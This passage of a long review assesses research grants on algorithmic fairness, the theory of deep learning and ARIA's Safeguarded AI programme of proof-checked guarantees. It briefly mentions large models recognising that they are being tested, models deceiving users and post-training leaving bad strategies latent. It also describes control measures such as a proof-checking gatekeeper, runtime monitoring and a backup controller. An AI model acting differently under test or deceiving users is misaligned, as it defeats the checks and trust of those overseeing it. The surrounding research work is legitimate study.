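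A cleverer program could not remove the conflict, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members who don't reoffend, and y the average score of those who do. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate:

(1 − p)x + py = p

Rearranging gives

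x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, so that the program is equally wrong about each, then the left side is the same for both and their base rates must be equal. The one exception is a program that predicts everybody perfectly, with x = 0 and y = 1, because the left side is then 0/0 and doesn't constrain the base rates. A score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect.

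Chouldechova derived a similar equation for programs that only sort people into high and low risk:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program rates high-risk, FNR is the share of reoffenders whom it rates low-risk, and PPV is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. In the COMPAS data, the reoffending rate p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. If PPV were 60% and FNR 40% for both groups (invented figures), FPR would be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white ones.

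So somebody has to choose between the definitions. Kleinberg and colleagues made no recommendation, but they pointed out that human judges who estimate risk face the same conflict. Both papers came out well before the grant and helped make the subject look ready for one.

### Multicalibration

Calibration is also easy to cheat. Suppose a community is poor on average but has many members who would repay a loan. A bank can give every member the same low score, equal to the community's average repayment rate. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but they shut out all the good borrowers.

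To prevent this, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, required calibration within a very large collection C of overlapping groups. A predictor is α-multicalibrated if, for every group S in C and every score v,

| average of p*_i over S_v − v | ≤ α

Here p*_i is the true probability for person i, and S_v is the set of people in S who receive the score v. The definition allows exceptions for up to a fraction α of each group. If α is 0.05 and C includes the group of self-employed women under 30, 65% to 75% of the women in that group with a score of 0.7 should repay.

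C can include every group that a computer can pick out with a simple rule, such as a combination of four attributes. Fifty yes-or-no attributes give about 3.7 million such combinations. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so it remains manageable even with millions of groups. Running time is a bigger difficulty because it grows in proportion to the number of groups, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no method can avoid substantial growth for every type of collection.

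The method itself is simple. It starts by giving everyone a score of 0.5, looks for a group whose scores are wrong on average, shifts them by the average error, and repeats. In an easier version of the problem, only the average score of each group has to be right. If a group makes up at least a fraction γ of the population and its average is off by more than α, each correction reduces the mean squared distance from the true probabilities by at least α²γ. That distance is at most 1/4 at the start, so the process needs no more than

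1 / (4α²γ)

corrections, or 250 if α and γ are both 0.1. (This leaves out the error from working with a sample.) Full multicalibration takes more steps, but it also ends.

These corrections hardly reduce accuracy. They can make any existing predictor multicalibrated while adding less than 6α to its mean squared error, and large corrections make it more accurate. This is an advantage over many other fairness rules, which require some loss of accuracy.

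Multicalibration does not equalise error rates, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argued that it often shouldn't. They imagined a forecaster who gives a rainy city an 80% chance of rain each day and a dry city 20%, and is right about both. The rainy city's mayor could complain that, on days that turned out sunny, the forecaster had given the rainy city a higher chance of rain than the dry city, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

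The example is less persuasive for crime or credit, where past discrimination may have produced the different base rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accepted this, and named "unfair" data as the most important problem their definition leaves out. The definition deals with discrimination that arises when a program learns from data. Multicalibration also cannot help qualified people if nothing in the data distinguishes them from unqualified people.

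This work came more than three years before the grant and was supported by the US National Science Foundation and the Israel Science Foundation. The collaboration mainly extended it. Roth, for example, applied the idea to ranges as well as single scores. A program whose recommended dose range is right for 95% of patients may be wrong every time for the same 5%. He and his colleagues treated prediction as a game in which an opponent who knows the right doses chooses the order of patients to cause as many errors as possible. The best strategy in that game works even when patients arrive one at a time.

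### Outcome indistinguishability

A score of 0.7 for one loan applicant is hard to interpret, because that person will either repay or default, and nobody can repeat the loan a hundred times and count the outcomes. In a Simons Foundation lecture, Cynthia Dwork of Harvard asked what probability means for an event that can't be repeated. She argued that without an answer, one cannot specify what an ideal algorithm should do.

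Dwork, Reingold, Rothblum and two colleagues proposed a way around this in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, which they posted in November 2020. They borrowed it from cryptography, where a string of digits is random enough if no fast test can tell it from a truly random one. Imagine a list of real people with what really happened to them. A second list has the same people, but the predictor makes up each outcome by tossing a coin weighted by that person's score. The predictor succeeds if, for every test A in a chosen family,

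| Pr[A accepts a real record] − Pr[A accepts a made-up record] | ≤ ε

How demanding this is depends on what information the tests are given. If they are given only the person and the outcome, a predictor passes when its scores are right on average in every group the tests can identify. If they are also given the score, the requirement is roughly multicalibration. Stricter tests can use the predictor's scores for other people, or its code. Dwork and her co-authors gave evidence that the stricter versions take much more computation to satisfy. They used this to argue that auditors should be able to query a program directly as well as see its past predictions.

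The definition guarantees that nobody limited to these tests can use the outcomes to prove the predictor wrong, but two predictors that satisfy it can still give the same person very different predictions. Suppose that half of a group will certainly repay, the other half will certainly default, and no allowed test can tell the halves apart. A predictor that gives everybody 0.5 satisfies the definition, and so does one that gives each person the correct 0 or 1. Which one the bank uses matters a great deal to someone who would certainly repay but can't get a loan.

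The grant can hardly have caused this work, because the paper appeared after the foundation announced the collaboration but before the funding began. The Sloan Foundation (2020) also gave Dwork's university $995,133 for a theory of scoring based on multicalibration and pseudorandomness, the area of mathematics that outcome indistinguishability comes from.

### Omniprediction

Programmers usually begin with a loss function, a formula for how bad each kind of mistake is, and train a program to keep the total loss low. If the loss function changes, they may have to retrain it. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that works for many loss functions.

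For example, a bank that loses $4 on each default and earns $1 on each repaid loan should lend if the chance of repayment is above 80%. A credit union that loses and gains equal amounts should lend if it is above 50%. Both can use the same scores if the scores are good enough. Formally, for every loss function ℓ in some family there must be a simple rule k_ℓ that turns scores into decisions, such that

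E[ℓ(o_i, k_ℓ(x_i))] ≤ min_{h∈H} E[ℓ(o_i, h(i))] + ε

Here E is an average over people, o_i is person i's outcome, x_i is that person's score, and H is a fixed set of programs used for comparison. The omnipredictor does almost as well as the best program in H, even if that program was trained specifically for ℓ.

Parikshit Gopalan, Reingold and three colleagues introduced the idea in 2021 and showed that a multicalibrated predictor already has this property for a wide class of convex loss functions. The result was surprising because a definition meant to protect minorities had solved a general problem in machine learning.

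The guarantee is weak if every program in H is bad. In its original form, it also covers only losses that add up over individuals, so it can't enforce comparisons between groups, such as equal error rates. Reingold and others later extended it to some such constraints. Omniprediction lets theorists make the predictions without deciding how much a wrongful refusal matters compared with a default, but somebody still has to decide that when choosing the loss function.

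Of the three definitions, this one is most plausibly a product of the grant. It appeared in the grant's first year, and Reingold was one of its inventors. But Gopalan worked in industry, so he could not have received the foundation's money.

### Critics of formal definitions

Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and three colleagues argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) that computer scientists often define the problem too narrowly. Even if a risk score satisfies a fairness formula, the court's decisions can be unfair, because a judge may follow the score for some defendants and ignore it for others. They also argued that no formula can settle what fairness means, because fairness is partly about procedure and people have to be able to contest its meaning.

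Ben Green made a related argument in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022). He argued that the conflict between calibration and equal error rates looks unavoidable because theorists analyse one decision in isolation, and that reformers could reduce the inequality that makes base rates differ or make the decision less harmful. Chouldechova's paper supports the second idea. She showed how unequal error rates lead to unequal punishment when people rated high-risk get stricter penalties, and noted that some agencies use risk scores to decide whom to help.

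The data can also mislead. Courts record arrests, which may depend on where the police patrol. In a Simons Foundation lecture, Solon Barocas explained that a program can accurately predict an outcome like arrest and still be unfair.

The theorists accept much of this. According to the Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting 2022*, the group started its first annual meeting from the position that no definition can fully capture the subject and that partial solutions "carry the risk of legitimizing discrimination". It invited the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who asked who decides when a program may use a variable that merely correlates with the outcome. Ligett defended the work more modestly, saying its purpose is to expose the trade-offs "so decision-makers are aware of them".

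Theorists can also include more of the social setting in their models. Kleinberg and his collaborators modelled a college system whose only goal is high average student performance over several generations. The system favoured poorer applicants because their degrees improved their children's prospects, an effect that a model of a single year's admissions would have missed.

The critics seem right that such models cannot determine what a society owes people, however many generations they cover. But a court or bank that uses scores still has to choose which kind of error to accept, and it will choose better if it knows the options. Green's proposals would often do more good than a better score, but most of them would need legislators to act.

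### Uses in medicine and policy

The clearest practical use is at Clalit Health Services, a large healthcare organisation in Israel. Researchers there found that standard risk models could be right on average but wrong for particular groups of patients. They used a multicalibration algorithm to correct two widely used models, one for heart disease and one for bone fractures.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when Israel had no detailed patient data, they used the same method with rough group statistics from China to build a predictor of death or serious illness. Clalit used the predictor to warn people at high risk, prioritise tests and guide treatment. This is an impressive result for such an abstract idea, but it predates the grant's funding.

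The collaboration has a better claim to have influenced Clalit's rules for introducing AI tools. Ran Balicer, who presented the rules in 2024, said they were heavily influenced by the group's work and annual meetings, according to the Simons Foundation's *2024 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting*. Kleinberg reported that his impossibility result had reached policy briefs and legislative testimony, but he gave no example of a resulting law or change in court practice.

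### Work from 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the group had turned much of its attention to generative AI. The older definitions assume a program that makes one kind of decision about many people, such as whether to grant a loan. A chatbot writes open-ended text for people who want different things, so equal error rates may have no clear meaning. At that year's meeting Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI, an outside speaker, proposed to study whether a chatbot is fair to the person using it, according to the Simons Foundation's *2025 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting*.

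At the *2026 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting*, Natalie Collina of the University of Pennsylvania spoke about two papers she wrote with Roth and others, *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2025) and *Collaborative Prediction* (2026). In their model, a doctor and an AI each know things the other doesn't, and they exchange predictions over several rounds. The papers prove that the two can combine their knowledge and predict better than either could alone.

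A third paper, *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, drops the assumption that the AI's aims match the doctor's. A drug company's AI might favour the company's products. If the doctor can consult several companies' models, and some weighted average of the companies' aims matches the doctor's own, then at equilibrium the doctor does as well as with one perfectly aligned model. This is a strong result, but it fails if all the companies share the same bias.

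Charlotte Peale of Stanford presented a way to separate uncertainty that more data could remove from uncertainty that would remain. A system can use this to decide whether to send a question to a small model, a larger one or a human expert. Dwork's group built an AI interviewer for job-seekers, some of whom boast while others leave out important skills. The group's fairness condition is that errors in rating skill should be almost uncorrelated with how people present themselves.

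Most of these papers are about prediction and cooperation, and fairness is secondary. This probably means both that the ideas are useful elsewhere and that the group has drifted from its original subject.

### Judging a project that is still defining its goal

The foundation's criteria include goals against which it can measure progress, but progress toward "a widely accepted understanding" is hard to measure. The foundation said it would judge success by the number of papers and the growth of the research community. Neither is a good test, because a fashionable but useless definition would do well on both.

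Better tests of a definition are whether it rules out known ways of cheating, whether it can be satisfied with reasonable effort, and whether it helps with problems it was not designed for. Multicalibration does well on all three. For example, Reingold and colleagues used it to carry statistical results from one population to another without knowing the second population in advance, and it performed about as well as a standard method that needs that information.

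A vague goal also makes it easy to claim credit for loosely related work. Reingold's 2024 review of the collaboration included a breakthrough by one of the PIs, Huijia Lin, on making software unreadable while keeping it working. The result is celebrated in cryptography but has little to do with fairness.

Reingold compared the field to cryptography in the 1980s, when many basic definitions were still missing, and pointed out that cryptographers also need several notions of secrecy. The comparison works for the bank that gives a whole community the same score, because almost everyone can see that something has gone wrong. It works less well for COMPAS, because ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about whether the same numbers showed a failure, whereas cryptographers generally agree when somebody has broken a code.

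The collaboration has therefore clarified the choices without settling what fairness means. It made calibration a much stronger protection and showed that this reduces accuracy only slightly, but the choice between calibration and equal error rates is as unresolved as it was in 2016. That is still a respectable result, given that "fairness" had no agreed meaning, just as "aligned" has none. The members started with theorems and a definition that a computer could satisfy, which helped by giving them something precise to work on while the larger question stayed open.

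## The Physics of Learning and Neural Computation: a collaboration on how AI works

The Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, directed by Stanford physicist Surya Ganguli, tries to explain how AI systems acquire their abilities. Of all the Simons grants, it is the closest to alignment theory. It studies existing systems that researchers can measure but nobody can explain very well. This is a more ordinary scientific problem than the one facing the fairness group, which had to work out what "fairness" meant.

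These systems are neural networks, which are very large formulas with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. Researchers with access to a network can record every weight and every change, but Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that networks are hard to understand because so many parts interact.

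### The 2020 awards on deep learning

The Simons Foundation had funded work on this subject before. In January 2020 it joined the US National Science Foundation (NSF) in a call for research on the foundations of deep learning, or learning with networks of many layers. The call offered $20 million, half from each funder, for two five-year projects (NSF, 2020). Each team had to combine mathematicians, statisticians, electrical engineers and theoretical computer scientists, and to submit a separate plan for evaluating its progress.

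That August, NSF announced the two winning teams, which were awarded $10 million each. Peter Bartlett of Berkeley led one, and René Vidal of Johns Hopkins led the other, THEORINET, which aimed to explain existing networks and design new ones with guaranteed reliability. The Simons Foundation's *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning* lists 27 investigators across the two teams.

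Bartlett's team started from three hypotheses:

- Training is easier when a network has far more weights than it needs.
- A network can fit its training data exactly and still do well on new data, because the training method favours some solutions over others.
- Many layers let a network build complicated functions out of simple ones.

A model with two weights illustrates the second hypothesis. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, with 5 as the right answer. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit this example, including (5, 0). But gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in proportion to the inputs, so from (0, 0) it can only move towards (1, 2), where it stops. That is the smallest pair of weights that fits, even though the training goal was only to fit the example.

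It is hard to say exactly what the $20 million bought. Bartlett and his teammates Andrea Montanari and Alexander Rakhlin set out the statistical view of deep learning in a 2021 survey. Simon and colleagues think that the principles of this view are right but that nobody has specified how real networks implement them. Yi Ma of THEORINET credits the award and two other grants in the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), though the research behind the book began in 2018. The awards evidently supported an already active field, which did not reach a general theory in those five years.

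### Seventeen investigators or twenty-two

The Simons Foundation launched the new collaboration in August 2025, and work began that September, about when the 2020 awards were due to end. The grant has the usual terms of up to $2 million a year for the first four years. The launch notice lists 17 principal investigators, including Ganguli, none of whom had been on either 2020 team. Most are physicists, but the group also includes the computer scientist Yann LeCun of New York University, a founder of deep learning. The average share is about $118,000 a year, the same as in the Ultra-Quantum Matter group.

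Stanford University's *Three reasons why universities are crucial for understanding AI* also gives the number of investigators as 17, as does Papageorgiou's *EPFL joins global Simons quest to unlock the science behind AI* (2025). The OneNeuro Initiative's *Four Johns Hopkins scholars selected for Simons Foundation collaborations* (2025) instead gives 22 "co-PIs". That figure probably combines the 16 investigators other than the director with the collaboration's six affiliates, who include Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. If so, 17 people have a share of the grant.

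The collaboration is a little older than its funding. One member's laboratory, the Pehlevan Group, announced the collaboration's website in November 2024 (*Physics of Learning Collaboration*, 2024). Letters of intent for Simons grants are due in autumn, so the members may have come together in the hope of winning one.

### Data, architecture and training

Maissam Barkeshli, a physicist at the University of Maryland and one of the investigators, describes three ingredients of an AI system: the training data, the architecture of the network (how the parts of the formula connect) and the algorithm that trains it. The collaboration wants to know how these combine to produce abilities that none of them has alone.

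Even the model with two weights depends on all three. The data supplied the single example, the architecture was a weighted sum, and the algorithm started at (0, 0). If the same algorithm had started at (4, 0), it would have stopped at (4.2, 0.4). Both sets of final weights give the right answer on the training example, but for a new input of x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, the model started at (0, 0) predicts 4 and the one started at (4, 0) predicts 8.8. In a network with billions of weights, nobody can work out these effects by hand.

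Physicists are used to this kind of problem. Barkeshli normally studies how electrons in a material collectively become a superconductor, which no single electron can do. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Physicist Selected for Prestigious Simons Collaboration*, the members plan to pick out striking phenomena in AI, study each in isolation in small working groups, and then combine their findings. This is a sensible way to start on a vague question, but it leaves combining the findings, which is likely to be the hardest part, until the end.

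### Ganguli's case for universities

Ganguli gave Stanford University three reasons for doing this work in universities. He said that companies care more about performance than about explanations, that physics has tools for systems with billions of interacting parts, and that universities publish what they learn, while "walls of secrecy are being erected" around the leading companies.

The point about secrecy is the strongest. Outsiders can't check or build on a theory that a company keeps to itself, and they need one most if they want to judge whether the company's product is safe. The argument from physics is weaker, since companies often hire physicists. Kaplan is one, and he was first author on the 2020 study, done with OpenAI, that made scaling laws famous. These laws describe how a model improves with more data, more computing or a larger network, and explaining them is one of the collaboration's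 main goals.

Ganguli is partly right about companies' priorities. A company has little reason to spend years on a small model it will never sell, and a theory has to begin with such models. But companies do study the insides of their models, and Simon and colleagues associate one large branch of that research with Anthropic in particular.

### Why image generators are original

The best example of what such a theory can do comes from image generators. Diffusion models are a common type. During training, a program adds more and more random noise to real images, and a network learns to remove it. To make a new image, the network starts with pure noise and removes it step by step.

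Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, started from a known puzzle. A network that learned this task perfectly could only reproduce its training images. Let φ be the noisy picture at some step, φ_i the i-th training image and v the variance of the noise. The network has to estimate the direction in which the picture becomes more probable, and the exact answer is

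s(φ) = (1/v) Σ_i W_i (√(1 − v) φ_i − φ)

Here W_i is the probability that φ started out as training image i. Each term pulls the picture towards a shrunken copy of one training image, and the pull is stronger when φ is more likely to have started as that image. This leads to a runaway effect that turns the picture into an exact copy of a training image. Suppose there are two training images, and the squared distances from φ to their shrunken copies are 1.0 and 1.2. When v is 0.5, the probabilities are 55% and 45%. When v has fallen to 0.01, the same distances give the nearer image a probability of more than 99.99%.

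Real generators make new pictures, so they must fail at the task somehow. Kamb and Ganguli traced the failure to two properties of convolutional networks, a standard architecture for images. Each pixel's next change depends only on a small patch around it, and the network applies the same rule at every position. They worked out the best possible s(φ) under these two restrictions. The formula is almost the same, but the sum now runs over all small patches of all the training images, and each pixel has its own set of probabilities. Different corners of a picture can therefore follow different training images, which produces a mosaic of patches that fit together locally.

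Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A perfect network could produce only those two. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the restricted version can produce any black and white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch. A lone black pixel on white fails this condition, but a black stripe two pixels wide meets it, because six of the nine pixels in each black pixel's patch are black. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

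To test the theory on real images, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the two resulting images. They used four standard collections of small images, showing digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. They measured the match by r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction. For the best-predicted network on each collection, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96. The formula needs no training, but they had to take the patch size at each step from the trained networks.

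The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last steps the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the picture turns into a leg or not without information about how many legs there already are. Researchers in this field rarely predict an individual error and explain its cause, and safety researchers would most like to be able to do this for larger systems.

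The match is weaker for networks with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of an image influence one another. On one such network the median r² fell to 0.77, still above the 0.48 for a theory of pure copying. Attention often seemed to turn the mosaic into recognisable objects, and the theory doesn't explain how. This is a serious gap because generators of complex images need attention.

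The paper appeared in December 2024, nine months before the collaboration's funding began. Ganguli thanked the Simons Foundation for support, but this grant can't have paid for the work.

### How much text a language model needs

One result from the grant is about language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. A model's average error, or loss, falls as a power of the amount of training text. Companies use such power laws to decide how much data to collect, but they have had to find the exponent by experiment.

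Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated it from two properties of the text. The first is that tokens far apart have less to do with each other. The strength of the correlation at a distance of n tokens falls roughly as n^(−β). Anyone who estimates correlations from P tokens of text makes a random error of about 1/√P, so the correlations are detectable only up to the distance n* at which the two are equal:

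n* = P^(1/(2β))

The second property is that more context makes the next token easier to predict, but with diminishing returns. The uncertainty that still more context would remove falls as n^(−γ). If a model quickly learns to use everything within the distance n*, then the loss it could still get rid of depends only on how far back it can look:

L − L_∞ ∝ (n*)^(−γ) = P^(−γ/(2β))

L_∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited text. Cagnetta and colleagues measured β and γ for a set of simple stories and for a set of Wikipedia articles.

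| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | Fall in removable loss with ten times the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 35% |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 28% |

They then trained language models from scratch on increasing amounts of each text. For the stories, the measured exponent agreed with the prediction, within the errors, in fits to as many as ten of the first twelve amounts of text. It also agreed in the fit to all eight amounts from Wikipedia, but the error range there is wide, so that test is less demanding.

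One of the two properties, γ, was hard to measure because there are far too many possible contexts to count, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained language models. This looks a little circular, since γ is supposed to be a property of the text. To address this, they showed that several architectures gave consistent results, as did a method that only counts earlier occurrences of a phrase.

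The groups of two investigators, Ganguli at Stanford and Matthieu Wyart at Johns Hopkins, wrote the paper together, and it acknowledges the collaboration by name. Wyart and Francesco Cagnetta had published the idea of a growing horizon in 2024, in work on artificial languages. They would probably have tried it on real text without the collaboration, but the joint authorship is at least the kind of cooperation the foundation wants from these grants.

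### The first fifteen months

Other papers credit the grant as one of several funding sources. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026), Cengiz Pehlevan, an investigator at Harvard, lists the collaboration along with an NSF award, two DARPA grants and a Harvard fund.

The group has also put recorded lectures by its investigators online. It met in New York on September 24 and 25, 2026, and the Simons Foundation's *2026 Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation* lists six investigators and two outside speakers on the programme. Michael Douglas of Harvard reviewed the group's first solvable models of reasoning. These are simplified networks that work through a problem in steps, and the mathematics shows when deeper reasoning helps, stops helping or does harm. Yasaman Bahri discussed models that learn only from the statistics of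 pairs of tokens but still develop some of the internal structure of large language models.

Wyart claimed in his talk that machines can learn some artificial languages much more efficiently by predicting in an abstract space instead of predicting tokens. LeCun, a member of the group, has promoted that approach for years, so he has a strong interest in whether the claim is right.

This is a respectable first year, but much of the public record is the group's own summary of its work. The grant's effect is also hard to isolate. Simon and colleagues name the collaboration as one of several places where physicists who study deep learning meet, along with regular events in Santa Barbara, Aspen and Les Houches and an NSF institute. It from Qubit had to introduce two communities to each other, whereas Ganguli's members already had a community and mainly gained a common plan and money for young researchers.

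### The gap between university models and commercial ones

An obvious objection is that the theorists study toy systems. Kamb and Ganguli's images were only about 32 pixels wide. In the language experiments, the useful context reached a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Cagnetta and colleagues don't know whether their law holds at the scale of the leading models, which they note have context windows of 100,000 tokens or more and train on well over a trillion tokens.

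Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of large language models will take a long time. Their reply is that a theory of one part can be useful long before there is a theory of the whole. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is a good example. Engineers used to have to search for a new value when they made a network wider, and on a large model every trial is expensive. Theorists asked how the learning rate should change with width if the network is to keep learning useful internal features however wide it becomes. The answer has the form

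learning rate = η₀ × (width)^c

where the theory supplies the exponent c. Engineers can then find η₀ on a small, cheap model and use it on a large one. In one test on language models, the best learning rate fell as the networks grew under the standard rules but stayed nearly constant under the new ones.

This is a good reply because the theory is about the step from small to large networks, which the objection says theorists can't handle. However, the derivation assumes infinitely wide networks, and researchers are still working out why the rule works so well at ordinary widths. The rule also concerns only how efficiently a network trains. No similar rule exists for carrying a finding about a small model's aims over to a large one, and large models can do things that small ones may not do at all, such as recognising that somebody is testing them.

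### What bears on alignment

The collaboration aims to explain how networks learn, which is a different task from making them do what people intend. A theory could predict a model's loss precisely without showing whether the model will deceive its users. In its launch notice, the foundation refers to how networks "learn, compute, scale, reason and imagine", and none of the eight abstracts from the 2026 meeting mentions safety or alignment.

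Members have said a little about alignment in public. Ganguli told Stanford that "we try a lot of ad hoc stuff to bake human values" into language models, and that it isn't clear anyone has found the best way. The same article suggests that understanding training better would make it easier to control through the choice of data. This is plausible, but it is a hope about later applications and not part of the collaboration's plan.

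Simon and colleagues make a fuller case, arguing that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. None of them is among the 17 investigators, though one, Mason Kamb, wrote the diffusion paper with Ganguli. They also want to give interpretability a firmer theoretical basis. Researchers in that field look inside trained networks for the parts responsible for particular behaviour, and they often assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal signals. There is no agreed mathematical definition of such a "feature", and nobody knows exactly when the assumption fails. A theorem about when it fails would let safety researchers know when they could trust their tools, and is probably the most valuable thing this kind of theory could offer them.

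They also acknowledge that their subject is far from a model's intentions. They compare the study of AI to physics, biology and psychology, and put their own work at the physics end and a model's personality and goals under psychology. They prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to guarantees about the worst case. The average is what matters for planning a training run, but a model that behaves well 99.9% of the time can still do great harm in the remaining cases.

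Andrew Saxe of University College London, who is from outside the collaboration, gave the talk closest to alignment at the 2026 meeting. Developers usually train a model on a great deal of text, then shape its behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Saxe asked whether the later stage creates new abilities or only changes how often the model uses old ones. In his solvable model, later training only reweights strategies from the first stage. But in experiments with an artificial grammar, networks first strengthened simple steps and then combined several of them into new procedures, which let them solve problems that had been nearly impossible before. For safety, this means that later training may make a bad strategy rare without removing it, and could also produce new bad strategies if it does more than reweight.

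Another doubt is whether people need to build this theory, since AI may soon do it for them. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues thought it unlikely that AI working alone would suddenly solve the theory of deep learning. That forecast seems less likely to hold since OpenAI released proofs that October. They also argued, more convincingly, that people who want to oversee AI systems need a theory they can understand, unless they are willing to let the systems oversee themselves.

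For now the work is more useful for building AI than for controlling it. According to the Pehlevan Group's *Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation* (2025), the aim is to "understand and improve" how large networks learn. Eva Silverstein of Stanford hopes for smaller networks that do more with fewer connections, and Pehlevan's 2026 talk covered industry's adoption of ideas for cheaper training. This could be bad for alignment, because it may speed up development of the systems that people are struggling to control. Cheaper training also helps safety researchers at universities, but the companies have far more to gain.

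## Safeguarded AI: a programme manager directs mathematical work on AI safety

Safeguarded AI is a British research programme that tries to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which follows the ARPA model, funds it with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme had safety as its goal from the start, while Ganguli's collaboration studies how AI works and might help with safety later. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad", conceived the programme and ran it until early 2026 while working for the funder, ARIA. ARIA calls the job Programme Director, but it is a programme manager's job and very different from a collaboration director's.

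The programme began in 2024 and should end in late 2027. Some of its funding went to 22 teams of theorists, whose mathematics is abstract enough for a Simons Collaboration.

### From tests to guarantees

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan that ARIA calls a programme thesis, starts from the weakness of ordinary safety tests. Developers ask a model a fixed set of questions and count the unsafe answers, or they pay skilled people to provoke it into bad behaviour. A bad answer proves a problem exists, but a clean result gives little evidence about how the model would answer questions nobody asked. Users also build models into larger programs that the testers never see.

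Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that would hold for every situation in a very large set. It would have these parts:

- a mathematical model of the part of the world the AI acts on, such as a power grid, including what nobody knows about it;
- a specification, which defines harm in terms of that model and limits its probability;
- a proof that the AI stays within the limit as long as the model is right.

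The specification has to cover the world as well as the AI's outputs, because the same output can be harmless in one place and deadly in another. One of Dalrymple's examples is

P(someone comes to harm who would have been safe if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000

People would take far too long to write such models and proofs for a whole power grid. Dalrymple therefore wanted AI systems to draft the models, which human experts would check, and to search for the proofs. A small, simple program would then check each proof. He called this arrangement a "gatekeeper", because no AI system would go into use until its proof had passed. The AI that finds a proof does not have to be trustworthy, since a wrong proof fails the check. But the AI may fail to find a proof for a system that is safe, as ARIA admitted to applicants.

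### A worked example

Suppose an AI orders medicine for a hospital and has to build up the stock from 7 boxes to 30. In the model, the stock rises or falls by one box each day. Nobody knows the exact chance q of a fall, which may vary from day to day, but under the AI's plan it never exceeds 20%. The specification requires the chance of running out before the stock reaches 30 to be below 1 in 10,000.

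A few thousand simulations would say little about such a rare event, and each would have to assume particular values of q. A proof can use a score instead. If there are n boxes, let the score be

V(n) = (1/4)ⁿ

The score is 1 when the shelf is empty and shrinks as the stock grows. If it is V today, tomorrow it will be 4V after a fall and V/4 after a rise. Its average tomorrow is therefore

q × 4V + (1 − q) × V/4 = V × (1 + 15q)/4

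For any q up to 20%, this is no more than V, so the score can't rise on average. It equals 1 whenever the stock runs out, so the chance of running out can't be higher than the score at the start:

V(7) = 1/16,384 ≈ 0.00006

The plan passes. If the hospital had started with 6 boxes, the bound would have been 1/4,096, and the gatekeeper would have rejected the plan.

Mathematicians call a score like this a supermartingale. It makes a good certificate, meaning evidence a simple program can check, because it may be very hard to find but takes only a line of algebra to check. For complicated systems, the score can be a neural network trained by an AI. One of the 22 theory teams, led by Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham, works on supermartingale certificates.

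The proof's guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If deliveries get worse and the stock falls on 30% of days, the chance of running out is about 1 in 380, and nothing in the proof would reveal the change. Dalrymple's plan therefore included software to compare incoming data with the model while the AI is working. In one version, a simpler backup controller takes over if the software can't certify the AI's next action in time.

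### Three areas and their budgets

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas and matched each to a reason people gave for thinking that the idea would fail.

| Area in 2024 | Objection | Advertised funding |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | £5.4m for theory, £14.2m for software and interfaces, £4.4m for social questions |
| Machine learning | An AI that provably met a specification couldn't compete economically | £18m |
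| Applications | Nobody would use it | not given |

The theory figure is the sum of £3.5 million for the first year and an estimated £1.9 million for the second. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* gives the software budget, which was for three to six teams. ARIA (2024) offered £3.4 million, and a further £1 million later, for work by economists, lawyers and social scientists. This leaves about £17 million for everything else, including applications.

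By the end of the programme, Dalrymple hoped to show an AI with a guarantee outperforming existing methods in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid. His larger hope was that governments and companies would agree to use the most powerful AI only with such guarantees. He used a simplified game-theory model to argue that they might agree if the method was ready within 15 years and gave them more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way.

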